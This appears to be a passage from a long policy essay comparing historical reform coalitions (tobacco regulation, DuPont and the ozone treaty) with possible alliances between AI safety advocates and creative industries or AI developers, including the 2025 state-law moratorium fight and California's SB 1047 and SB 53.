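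Health groups wanted the FDA to control what went into cigarettes and how companies sold them, so that fewer people would smoke. Philip Morris, which sold about half the cigarettes in the country, had different reasons. Limits on advertising and new products make it harder for rivals to win customers from the market leader, and supporting regulation could also improve the company's reputation. Its competitors opposed the bill, complaining that it would strengthen the market leader's position, according to Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks*.

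In 2002 the American Cancer Society and other health groups backed a stronger bill than Philip Morris wanted, and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, in *If Philip Morris is Serious About…*, accused the company of playing "a cynical public relations game". The two sides later negotiated. In Democracy Now!'s *Up in Smoke*, the physician Joel Nitzkin, a critic of the deal, said the health groups had decided that Congress would never pass a bill without Philip Morris's endorsement. They may have been right. Even with the company's support, the version the Senate passed in 2004 and the one the House passed in 2008 did not become law.

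President Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009. The law let the FDA set standards for tobacco products, required larger health warnings, and banned words such as "light" that implied a safer cigarette. It did not allow the agency to ban all cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero.

Philip Morris's existing brands, including Marlboro, got the easiest treatment, because products on sale on 15 February 2007 could stay on sale without FDA review. A new product, even a less harmful cigarette, needed the agency's authorisation, usually after its maker had shown either that selling it was appropriate for public health or that it was substantially equivalent to an older product.

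The act banned fruit, candy and other flavours in cigarettes but exempted menthol, a mint compound that numbs the throat and makes smoke less harsh. The banned flavours had a tiny share of the market, while menthol cigarettes now make up more than a third of sales. An anonymous participant in the negotiations said Philip Morris would have abandoned the bill if it had banned menthol. The exemption also helped companies that had opposed the act, including the maker of Newport, the leading menthol brand.

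Congress exempted menthol but told a scientific committee to study it and left the FDA free to ban it by regulation. In 2011 the committee concluded that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health, but the FDA did not propose a ban until 2022. The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026) cites research suggesting that a ban could prevent 650,000 early deaths over four decades.

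The proposal drew 175,000 comments, and 97 percent of them were form letters against it. Nearly half of the letters copied wording from campaigns by Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, or Reynolds American, which now makes Newport. The FDA missed two deadlines. In April 2024 the Biden administration postponed the ban indefinitely, citing the amount of feedback, and the Trump administration dropped it in 2025.

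Form letters rarely change a rule, and they may have served here mainly as an excuse. President Biden was seeking re-election and needed Black voters, and about 80 percent of Black smokers use menthols. The White House met police and civil rights organisations, some of which had taken tobacco money, and they warned that a ban would lead to illegal sales and biased policing. The Examination notes that researchers found neither problem after Canada and the European Union banned menthol.

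Health groups did better in the states. The 2009 act allows states to set stricter limits on tobacco sales than federal law does, so Massachusetts could end menthol sales in 2020. California passed a similar law that year. Tobacco companies paid to put it to a referendum, and voters upheld it in 2022.

The FDA used its review of new products to refuse more than a million applications for flavoured vaping products. But the big tobacco companies now sell vapes and nicotine pouches themselves, so the review that once shielded their cigarettes from new competitors also delays their own new products, a result that neither side probably foresaw. Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice (2026), in *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up*, report that the FDA has loosened its regulation of new vapes and pouches, which could bring hundreds more to market. Paediatricians, health groups and parents sued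 over the policy, according to Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*. In September 2026 the agency said it was reconsidering the review rule.

Whether the bargain was worthwhile depends on what would have happened without it. The share of American adults who smoke has fallen by almost half since 2009, but it was already falling, and many smokers have switched to vaping. The bargain did give health groups an agency with legal authority over tobacco, which they had lacked.

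### DuPont and the ozone layer, 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The American company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to produce CFCs. It promised to stop making them if credible research showed a serious threat, and meanwhile lobbied against restrictions.

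*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how consumers turned against spray cans containing CFCs and the United States banned most of them in 1978, while European producers kept selling them. The lost sales left American producers with too many factories, and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s. It stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, when scientists lowered their estimates of the damage and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules. Customers would not pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs.

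In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Environmental groups called for immediate cuts, and both they and the EPA wanted to end CFC production within ten years. DuPont preferred 20 to 30 years. It expected strict American rules if it did nothing, and it wanted an international agreement that would also bind its European competitors. In September 1986 it announced its support for limits. *DuPont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon/Ozone/Greenhouse Issues* (1986) said that substitutes could be available in volume within roughly five years if the company had the right incentives.

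DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, with fewer competitors able to make them. Buyers had little reason to fight this. If a $500 refrigerator contained $1 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $9 to its cost, less than 2 percent.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Environmentalists got the first binding international cuts, although they had wanted a complete ban. DuPont got limits that also applied to its competitors and a slower timetable than the EPA had proposed.

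The agreement soon became much stricter. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. "A late conversion is better than no conversion at all," said David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000, and the United States later moved its deadline up to the end of 1995. The Protocol has halted 99 percent of the production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

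DuPont did not get everything it had planned for. Congress taxed the extra profits that producers made on CFCs as supplies shrank. Electronics companies, among DuPont's most profitable customers, switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for its substitute. Some of the new chemicals, called HCFCs, also damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did. Multinational Monitor (1990) accused DuPont of preserving its market by renaming the problem. DuPont told Congress that the industry needed HCFCs, but Congress limited them in 1990 and scheduled an eventual ban on the most common one.

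Other substitutes, called HFCs, spare the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to cut their use under the same treaty. American chemical companies, which had newer substitutes to sell, supported a 2020 law to cut HFC use in the United States.

### How much did DuPont's interest matter?

DuPont said it had followed the science. An executive told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects during the week in 1988 when the company decided to stop making CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe think the important decision came in 1986, when DuPont already knew that limits on CFCs would create a market for its substitutes. If so, the executive's statement could be true and still be weak evidence of the company's motives, because DuPont had already settled the commercial question.

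Some writers give companies a larger part in the treaty. Smith (1998) suggests that firms such as DuPont may have made the treaty possible, because governments might not have agreed to cuts without assurance that substitutes would be available. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, accepts that governments pushed companies to develop new technology, but argues that this explanation leaves out the power companies had because they controlled the technology.

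Maxwell and Briscoe's account gives two reasons to doubt that DuPont's interest in CFC substitutes was the original cause. European producers had the same long-term interest but resisted strict limits, and DuPont itself gave up its research when the threat of regulation faded. Substitutes became valuable only because officials seemed likely to restrict CFCs, so the threat of a law created the interest that then helped to pass a stronger law.

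The case of methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, suggests that industry's interest still mattered a good deal. Its producers had no equally profitable replacement, and they and American farm businesses opposed a ban. Rich countries agreed to phase it out by 2005, but the United States obtained exemptions for its farmers for years afterwards. The comparison is imperfect because experts also disagreed more about whether the alternatives would work.

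### What separated the outcomes

Three cases are too few to show how often such alliances succeed. They are also well known because each produced a major measure that people went on to argue about, so they leave out coalitions that collapsed before a vote. Estimating a success rate would take something like Baumgartner's random sample of lobbying issues. The cases can still suggest what reformers should find out about a partner before agreeing to a deal.

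| | Coal, 1977 | Tobacco, 2009 | CFCs, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the partner wanted | Scrubbers on every new plant | Stable rules that favoured the market leader | Limits on CFCs that would create a market for substitutes |
| Who settled the technical terms | Congressional staff, then the EPA under pressure from coal and power companies | Health groups, Philip Morris and members of Congress | Governments, advised by scientific panels |
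| Route to a stricter rule | The EPA could lower the ceiling | The FDA could ban menthol | Governments could speed up the cuts |
| Result | Ceiling unchanged in 1979 | Menthol ban proposed in 2022 and dropped in 2025 | Full phase-out agreed in 1990 |

The industry partner's interest best explains how these alliances turned out. Coal producers benefited from scrubbers, which were only one way to clean the air, so they opposed a lower emissions ceiling that would have cleaned it more cheaply. Philip Morris wanted regulation but lost money whenever a customer quit smoking, which was the health groups' goal. DuPont gained from the disappearance of CFCs, which environmentalists wanted, and in 1991 its executives urged the EPA to move faster. But it opposed environmentalists when they went after HCFCs, because those were its own substitutes for CFCs.

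The evidence on who wrote the technical terms is weaker. Philip Morris negotiated the tobacco bill, and the terms on menthol and existing products suited it. The coal producers did not need to write the scrubber clause, because House staff had already drafted it for other reasons. DuPont also had a role in the ozone talks. One of its scientists was the only industry member of the panel whose 1988 findings led to the phase-out, and the rich countries refused to make companies license their substitutes to poorer countries. But governments set the timetable, and the Protocol required them to review the science at least every four years.

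All three measures gave somebody the legal power to tighten them, so that power alone cannot explain the different results. It was easier to use under the Protocol, because governments can speed up cuts to chemicals already on its list without every country having to ratify the change. Governments also had the support of producers who wanted their customers to switch sooner. When the EPA and the FDA tried to go further, the reformers' former industry partners opposed them.

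## Should safety advocates ally with the industries that AI threatens?

In December 2022 digital artists filled ArtStation, a website where they display their work, with protests against AI-generated art. Some people began organising to hire a lobbyist to press for tighter copyright law. People who feared an AI catastrophe had a reason to help, because stricter copyright might slow AI down. But groups that support the same measure can have different goals. Coal producers and environmentalists both once wanted power plants to use scrubbers, but they disagreed over how much sulphur the plants could emit.

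### Barnett's case against

Matthew Barnett, who later warned that a pause on AI might never end, argued against such an alliance in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (2022). He worried that safety advocates would work for artists' own proposals because any obstacle to AI seemed better than none. He did not object to anyone who merely said "I agree with delaying AI, but not for that reason".

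The artists feared for their incomes, so the laws they wanted would reduce the risk of catastrophe only by coincidence. Barnett also thought that limits on data were a poor way to slow AI. Developers need chips, data and better algorithms, and if a law restricts one of these, the others keep improving. The choice of restriction also affects what kind of AI they build. If Congress let companies train only on works in the public domain, he suggested, talking to a model might feel like talking to someone from more than 95 years ago. Researchers working on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend, can now use almost any public data they think will help, but they might lose some of it under a strict copyright regime.

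Barnett also warned that a bad set of rules could be very hard to replace with a better one. The research on how long laws last gives this some support. The first AI laws were weakened quickly, but publishers and record companies would defend a law that made developers pay for training data, so his warning applies best to the kind of law the artists wanted.

He made one exception. If very powerful AI was less than five years away, he wrote, there might be little to do except help "vaguely friendly groups" pass badly designed rules, which he called desperate but sensible. Suppose a poor copyright law is worth 1 unit and a good safety law is worth 5, and the good law has a 50 percent chance of passing in time if nothing else passes first. If passing the poor law cut that chance to 20 percent, advocates would gain 1 unit but lose an expected 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 units, so they should oppose it. But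 if time were so short that the good law had only a 10 percent chance anyway, the expected loss would be at most 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 units, even if the poor law eliminated that chance, so advocates should accept it.

The five years after Barnett's essay end in December 2027, so anyone who expects very powerful AI by then can fairly say that his exception applied when he wrote it. Someone deciding today has to consider the five years to 2031. Short timelines are also no longer held only by people who want strict rules. The policy researcher Dean Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, wrote in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) that the most advanced systems will "soon likely meet or exceed" human performance on a wide range of cognitive tasks.

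Barnett also correctly predicted that there would be other chances to regulate AI explicitly to prevent disaster. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed rules on catastrophic risk since 2022, and none of them depended on a copyright law. But the American rules mostly require transparency, which is modest progress for four years of waiting.

### What his critics said

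Several readers replied that nobody had proposed adopting the artists' whole programme, and that a successful alliance would press only for the aims both groups shared. Barnett largely accepted this. He said he was not asking people to refuse to collaborate, but that he would not endorse, for example, paying for the artists' lobbyist. That left open whether a partner would keep to the shared aims if somebody offered it a separate deal.

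Other readers thought Barnett had overestimated how much choice safety advocates would have. One wrote that with luck and dedication they might get a say in policy, alongside people who all had other priorities. Another argued that opposition to AI would grow anyway, and that unless someone approached its leaders early, they would get bad policies passed without safety advocates' advice. The state safety laws are some evidence against these readers' view, because legislators wrote them mainly about catastrophic risk. The view is more convincing for Congress, where a bill needs far more votes.

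The longest argument was about whether limits on training data would hurt alignment research. One reader doubted that copyright law would affect the data most useful for alignment, such as people's ratings of a model's answers, because little of it is public. Another could not think of a way that data limits would hurt alignment researchers more than researchers making models more capable. A third argued that developers pass on human values largely by training models to imitate what people write, so training on a narrower set of writers might leave a model with a poorer grasp of what people care about.

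In one reply, a reader argued that the effect of a limit on computing and data depends on where it is set. In the reader's example, developers could build powerful AI with 10 units of computing and data if they understood the right algorithms but ignored safety, with 15 units if they also made it safe, and with 30 units by brute force, using methods like today's that nobody knows how to make safe. A limit of 20 units would stop the brute-force route and leave room for the safe one. A limit of 12 would allow only the unsafe design. A limit of 5 would stop all three and gain time, but if governments raised it gradually, they would allow the unsafe design before the safe one. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the reader called the conclusion uncertain.

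It now looks doubtful that copyright law will keep data away from developers, as both sides assumed it would. Carrier and Slater (2025), in *Worried About AI Monopoly?*, note that developers who cannot use pirated books can scan second-hand ones. Anthropic, a leading developer, could afford to do this and spent "tens of millions of dollars" on it, according to the blog Copyhype.

The critics' most serious objection was that a second chance might never come. Peter Barnett, a different researcher, argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as chips spread, as algorithms improve, or once somebody releases a catastrophically dangerous model. Because nobody may recognise the point of no return, he recommends modest steps now that would let governments act later. McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) found lawmakers more willing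 to regulate AI development but unlikely to do it quickly. The risk of losing the chance to regulate is a good argument for acting early, but requiring payment for training data would not help a government find or stop a dangerous training run.

### Lawsuits and consent rules

In 2023 one safety advocate drafted a plan to pay for European creators' lawsuits against companies that had trained models on their work. The advocate reasoned that courts could enforce existing law at once, whereas new safety laws would take years and lobbyists would weaken them. The plan was a template for later cases on working conditions, pollution and product safety. Another advocate wanted legislators to ban training on copyrighted work without the owner's consent. Owners could then set their own price, which would spread AI's profits more widely and slow automation wherever workers refused to sell.

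A supporter of the copyright lawsuits against AI developers compared safety advocates to an environmental group trying to stop a coal power plant. The group cares about carbon emissions, but the supporter argued that it would be foolish not to back local residents who object because the plant lacks planning permission and would spoil their view. However, a power plant that loses its case may never open, while a developer that loses a copyright case can pay and carry on training.

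Critics of the plan expected the lawsuits to be only a minor nuisance to the companies. They also worried that the suits would alienate sympathetic employees and that a lost case could set a harmful precedent.

Events have mostly supported the critics. Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026) records a November 2025 talk in which Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, counted 59 American lawsuits over generative AI. In June 2025, two federal judges had mostly accepted Anthropic's and Meta's argument that training on books was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Another judge had ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a rival's summaries of court cases. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over books it had taken from pirate libraries, but the settlement did not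 stop it from training models on books it had bought.

### How the state-law moratorium fell

The best test of a limited alliance came in the summer of 2025, when Congress considered stopping the states from regulating AI. The House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's budget bill in May. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, took it up in the Senate. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) calls the moratorium the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules.

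A budget bill's provisions must concern the budget, so Cruz tied the moratorium to federal grants for broadband and AI. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), this backfired. Opponents warned that a state which regulated AI could lose its share of both the $500 million in new money and an existing $42 billion broadband programme, so the fight now mattered to rural states with no particular interest in AI.

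Opponents of the moratorium had different reasons. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of more than 180 organisations whose members include record companies and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, wrote to Senate leaders on 23 May. It wanted states to be able to ban voice clones and make developers disclose whose work they had used. Journalists and trade unions wanted to keep state protections for workers. The journalists' union NewsGuild-CWA (2025) said that it did not oppose AI and had won more than three dozen contracts covering its use. Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote, among them Megan Garcia, who blames a chatbot for her son's suicide. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected too.

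Safety advocates were part of this coalition. Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which both campaign for rules on advanced AI, helped lead a joint letter from more than 130 organisations. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, signed it alongside composers, musicians, teachers and child-safety groups. The letter warned that "temporary" federal moratoriums can easily become permanent, as the history of copyright extensions suggests.

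Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, mattered most. Her state's music industry had campaigned for the ELVIS Act, which protects performers from AI imitation. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness. But an exempt law still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A law against AI voice clones burdens AI by design, so opponents argued that the ELVIS Act might fail this test. The trade-union federation AFL-CIO (2025) told senators that the compromise was "dangerously worse" than the original.

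Blackburn withdrew on Monday night, saying that the wording could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Washington Examiner, *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*). She joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, in proposing an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 shortly after four in the morning on 1 July. Even Cruz voted for it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote against.

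The margin makes the victory look easier than it was. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). That night a reporter counted three likely Republican votes against the moratorium. With all 47 Democrats, those three would have produced a 50–50 tie, and a tied amendment fails, so opponents needed one more Republican. According to the technology policy analyst Neil Chilson, who called the result "a really close win", party leaders preferred a near-unanimous result to a public split once it was clear that opponents had the votes. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this explanation in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* (2025).

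Mowshowitz also noticed that hardly anybody in the debate mentioned catastrophic risk. The Republicans who turned the vote talked about large technology companies, children, privacy and artists. He concluded that blocking a bad bill and passing a good one need different coalitions, because opponents can each object to whatever they dislike in a bill, while supporters have to agree on the text. One of his readers drew the opposite lesson, that safety advocates should win votes by filling their own bills with things other groups want. Those clauses might last as long as the safety rules.

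The music industry's part in the victory also depended on how Cruz drafted the exemption. If it had clearly protected the ELVIS Act and child-safety laws, Blackburn would have had much less reason to withdraw. Congress might then have barred states from regulating dangerous models for five years, while the music industry kept the law it cared about.

### What each partner would settle for

Blackburn's objection to overriding state laws was conditional. She said that Congress could not stop the states "until we pass something that is federally preemptive" (Complete Music Update, 2025). She first wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, which would place duties on online platforms used by children, and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a national right to control digital copies of their voice and appearance.

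| Opponent of the moratorium | What it stood to lose | What could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Musicians, actors and record companies | State protection against voice clones | The NO FAKES Act |
| Child-safety groups | State laws on chatbots and social media | The Kids Online Safety Act |
| Governors and state legislators | Their powers and possibly broadband money | A federal law that left most state powers intact |
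| Safety advocates | Any state rule on dangerous models | Binding federal safety rules |

A year later, the White House offered a similar trade, proposing to block state AI regulation for three years in return for both acts and an age-verification law (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). Blackburn led the work on the text. The package offered something to musicians and child-safety groups but had no safety rules for the most advanced models. Free-speech groups objected to the online-safety bills. Congress did not pass preemption in 2026, so the trade did not go through.

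Some of the moratorium's opponents had already responded favorably to the administration's plans. SAG-AFTRA said it supports the White House's March 2026 framework for overriding state AI laws, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’*. The union praised the framework's call for a law on digital replicas and agreed that courts should settle disputes over training. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, also welcomed the framework. Neither statement endorsed overriding state laws or cited it as a reason to oppose the framework.

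The RIAA, the record industry's trade group, has found allies among AI developers. When a Senate committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act in June 2026, RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026) listed AI developers among the bill's supporters, along with unions and child-safety groups. A voice-clone law places little burden on developers and gives them one national rule, so their support for it was easy to offer in a bargain.

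The 2025 victory hurt another partner. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) quotes Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, who said that Blackburn's withdrawal had "frozen whatever momentum was left" behind the Kids Online Safety Act. Hoefer had reason to discourage others from breaking such deals. But the same bill was offered again the following June, so the damage was not permanent.

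### What payment does to an ally

Few creators' organisations want to stop AI. Copyright Alliance's *How Creators and Creative Industries Are Pushing Back Against AI Theft* describes campaigns by musicians, authors, actors, illustrators and newspapers for consent, credit, payment and protection from deepfakes. Some also ask for help for workers who lose their jobs. Copyright Alliance's slogan is "Strong IP, Strong AI, Strong US". The Creators Coalition on AI, which 18 artists and film-makers founded in December 2025, wants rules for how the entertainment industry uses AI. None of these campaigns asks developers to stop building more capable models.

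Creative industries can be formidable when a government threatens their rights. In 2024, Britain proposed letting AI developers train on copyrighted work without paying. In protest, more than 1,000 musicians released an album of near-silence, about 10,000 writers put their names to an empty book, and national newspapers ran matching front pages. The government dropped its preferred option in March 2026. Like the campaign against the American moratorium, this one aimed to block a proposal.

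A licence fee from an AI developer gives a threatened industry less reason to want AI slowed down. Suppose AI summaries cost a newspaper $30 million a year in lost readers. A law that halted the AI service would then be worth $30 million a year to the newspaper. If the developer pays the newspaper $20 million a year, the same law is worth only $10 million a year, because the fee would stop too. If the fee is $40 million, the law would cost the newspaper $10 million a year, so the newspaper would have a reason to lobby for the developer.

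Large copyright owners have begun to sign deals with AI companies. Plagiarism Today's *The Copymight Coalition* names Disney's agreement with OpenAI, The New York Times' with Amazon, and the photo agency Getty's with the AI search company Perplexity. These deals have not ended the owners' disputes with AI companies. Disney and Universal sued the image company Midjourney in June 2025, six months before Disney's agreement with OpenAI. The Times was still suing OpenAI after it signed with Amazon, and in January 2026 it backed the Human Artistry Campaign's protest against unlicensed training. A deal with one developer makes an owner's work look more valuable, so it can strengthen the owner's case against other developers.

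Deals between a few companies don't yet show that industries change sides once they are paid. It is more relevant that these industries were asking for payment. A copyright owner with licensing deals with every large AI developer would have what it wanted, and would have no further complaint about a dangerous model if the developer paid its fees.

American copyright owners have accepted money in place of control before. In the late 1980s record companies tried to block digital audio tape, which made near-perfect copies of music. Samuelson describes the compromise that Congress passed in 1992, which allowed home copying and put a charge on recorders and blank tapes to compensate copyright owners. Computer makers got hard drives excluded, and within a few years people were copying music onto computers, which the charge did not cover.

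Individual artists are less likely to defect, because so little of the money reaches them. Carrier and Slater calculate that Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, was worth about $1 billion when it had trained on more than 2 billion images. If the company had been sold and all the proceeds given to the artists, they would have received 50 cents an image. In the Anthropic settlement, publishers and lawyers were to receive more than 60 percent, and authors would generally get about $1,500 a book.

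Illustrators and freelance writers will therefore probably still have a grievance after the studios and publishers settle, but they face the free-rider problem that Olson described. The Copymight Coalition is trying to overcome this problem by registering independent writers' work, suing developers as a group and selling joint licences, much as ASCAP does for songwriters. If the Coalition succeeds, it will be negotiating for fees too. Safety advocates looking for a lasting partner would do better with unions whose members fear replacement, since a licence fee paid to an employer does not save anyone's job. However, SAG-AFTRA's response to the White House framework shows that unions will also accept terms.

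### Would licence fees entrench the largest developers?

Carrier and Slater argue that requiring AI companies to license training data would also strengthen the companies that safety advocates most want to restrain. There is no complete register of copyright owners. Every comment on a website belongs to the person who wrote it, most books still in copyright are out of print, and old publishing contracts often do not say who controls AI rights. Only rich companies could afford to find out who owns what. Meta and Google could also train on what users post to Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, because their terms of service allow it. Most of the fees would go to large owners such as Universal Music, which holds publishing rights to more than 5 million songs.

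Copyhype replies that this gets the cause of concentration wrong. Chips, electricity and engineers cost money too, and nobody suggests giving them to developers for free to help start-ups. Collecting and cleaning unlicensed data is already expensive, as Anthropic's secret book-scanning project showed. If the law protected data, specialist firms could build licensed collections and sell them to developers of every size. Without that protection, only a company big enough to use the data itself would pay to create it. Copyhype also says that licensing looks impractical partly because developers never properly tried it. Meta, for example, began negotiating for books and stopped when it found most of them on a pirate site.

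Neither side measures the effect on competition, and that effect depends on how the fee works. If every developer had to pay $50 million for access to a standard collection, the fee would add 5 percent to the cost of a $1 billion model and triple the cost of a $25 million one. Under a fee of 2 percent of revenue, a start-up with $5 million in sales would pay $100,000. Carrier and Slater's objection is strong against a fixed fee or a separate negotiation with each owner, but much weaker against a fee that rises with revenue.

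A compulsory licence could work in that second way. Under one, owners cannot refuse, and the law or a public body sets the price. Plagiarism Today reported in December 2025 that India and the European Union were considering versions of this. A compulsory licence would remove most of the cost of finding and bargaining with owners, the main barrier Carrier and Slater describe. Samuelson doubts that collective schemes will work for AI. A court rejected one for Google's scanned books, and the Copyright Office dropped a similar idea after hostile responses.

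A compulsory licence would also remove owners' power to refuse, which is what attracted some safety advocates to copyright. No group of workers could hold back its data, so the law would no longer slow AI development. Developers would pay the industry a fee, and any developer that could afford it would be free to train whatever it liked.

### Licensed professions and a central regulator

Ball worries about what threatened industries would do once a regulator existed. Schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies are among the most powerful interests in American politics, and AI may take income from all of them. If Congress created a single agency with broad authority over advanced AI, each could lobby that agency for rules that protected its members. Ball's example, from a Nevada bill, is a requirement that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with that profession's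 work. Regulators have to weigh such a rule's benefit to lawyers against its cost to everyone who needs a will. Ball thinks legislators should make that choice in the open.

Ball proposes that developers opt in to inspection by competing private bodies, which the government would license and oversee. In return, developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Competition might make a single profession's influence over an inspector less valuable, because developers could switch to another. But it could also help developers by letting them choose lenient inspectors. Ball includes safeguards against this, and concedes that special interests will try to shape any form of AI regulation.

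Threatened professions have not needed a central regulator to win protection so far. Elected legislators passed Illinois's ban on AI therapy as an ordinary statute, as Ball would prefer, and it still protected a profession. His argument shows that a broad agency would give professions another way to get such rules, not that legislatures would refuse them.

If safety advocates built their majority from doctors, lawyers and publishers, they would make Ball's problem worse, because these groups would expect the agency to have power over the uses of AI that affected them. A narrower agency, with authority only over catastrophic risk from the largest models, could not require a lawyer to approve every will, and lawyers would have no reason to lobby for its creation.

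## Should safety advocates ally with AI developers?

An agency that regulated only the largest AI models would offer little to lawyers, doctors or publishers, so safety advocates would need other partners to create one. Some of the companies it would regulate have asked for regulation. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that regulating AI was essential, and proposed an agency that would license the most powerful models. But in August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI bill that did not require licences. Its rival Anthropic gave the bill hesitant support, and by 2026 was funding a campaign to elect candidates who favour regulation.

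### What developers can offer

Developers know things about their models that outsiders can't easily find out. Ball lists tasks that only a developer could take the main responsibility for, such as checking training data for security weaknesses and watching for illicit requests from users. Legislators who write rules on these tasks without developers' help may demand something impossible or overlook something easy. But relying on that help makes officials dependent on developers. Ball observes that, even without corruption, regulators find it hard not to defer to firms that know more than they do.

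A divided industry is easier to regulate than a united one. Money tends to work better for blocking laws than for passing them, so it helps a safety bill a good deal if one rich company breaks with the others. If one developer tells a senator that nobody could meet a testing requirement and another says it already meets it, the senator has a reason to doubt the first.

A developer may support a safety law that its rivals oppose because the law would help it commercially. Suppose that testing a new model costs $30 million and delays its release by a month. If one developer tests and its rival does not, the careful developer also loses $50 million in sales to the rival. If a law makes both of them test, each pays $30 million and neither takes customers from the other. The careful developer is then $50 million better off than before. The careless one is $80 million worse off, because it loses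 the extra sales and has to pay for tests, so it will fight the law harder than the careful one supports it.

Anthropic made a similar argument to the California legislature in 2025, when it endorsed SB 53, the successor to SB 1047. It said the bill would put into law what it and several other developers already did, and that without a law, competition might push them to cut back their safety work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives some theoretical support, using a mathematical model in which one company builds a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a suitable safety standard for both companies makes the product safer and better at its task than no regulation, because it commits each company to doing its share. A weak standard for the second company alone can make the product less safe. Nobody has tested this on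 real companies, but the result counts against the common industry proposal to regulate only the uses of AI.

### Licences and smaller rivals

In 2023, Altman proposed a licensing system that went further than any American AI law since. Developers would need the government's permission to build or release a powerful model, and the government could withdraw that permission. This appeals to safety advocates because officials could stop a dangerous model before it harmed anyone.

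The objection to requiring approval for AI models is that small firms often can't wait for it as long as large ones can. If approval takes six months, a start-up with enough cash for 18 months uses up a third of it waiting, while a developer with several models on sale keeps earning. Investors may also avoid a company that might never get approval. Officials would probably ask existing developers what a safe model looks like, and those developers could propose a definition based on their own models.

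Ball doubts that technology companies want such protection. He writes that the industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades, and cites the legal scholar Lina Khan's account of how Amazon planned its growth around existing antitrust law. One footnote about Amazon is thin support for a claim about a whole industry, and Altman's proposal for a licensing agency is an exception, at least in words. But OpenAI did not go on to campaign for one. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helps to fund, wants to block state AI rules. Blocking those rules would not keep start-ups out.

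The careful developer in the testing example doesn't need to shut out start-ups either. It gains when a law makes rivals of its own size run tests they would otherwise skip, so it could support a law that exempts small companies, as both California bills did. Support for a licensing system without such an exemption would be better evidence that a developer wanted protection from newcomers.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

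Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The table compares the final texts, which appear in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
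| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar harms; be able to shut a model down; do not release one that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model |
| Liability | The attorney general could seek damages, punitive damages and court orders | The attorney general can seek civil penalties |
| Audits | An independent audit every year from 2026 | None, but developers must say how far they used outside assessors |
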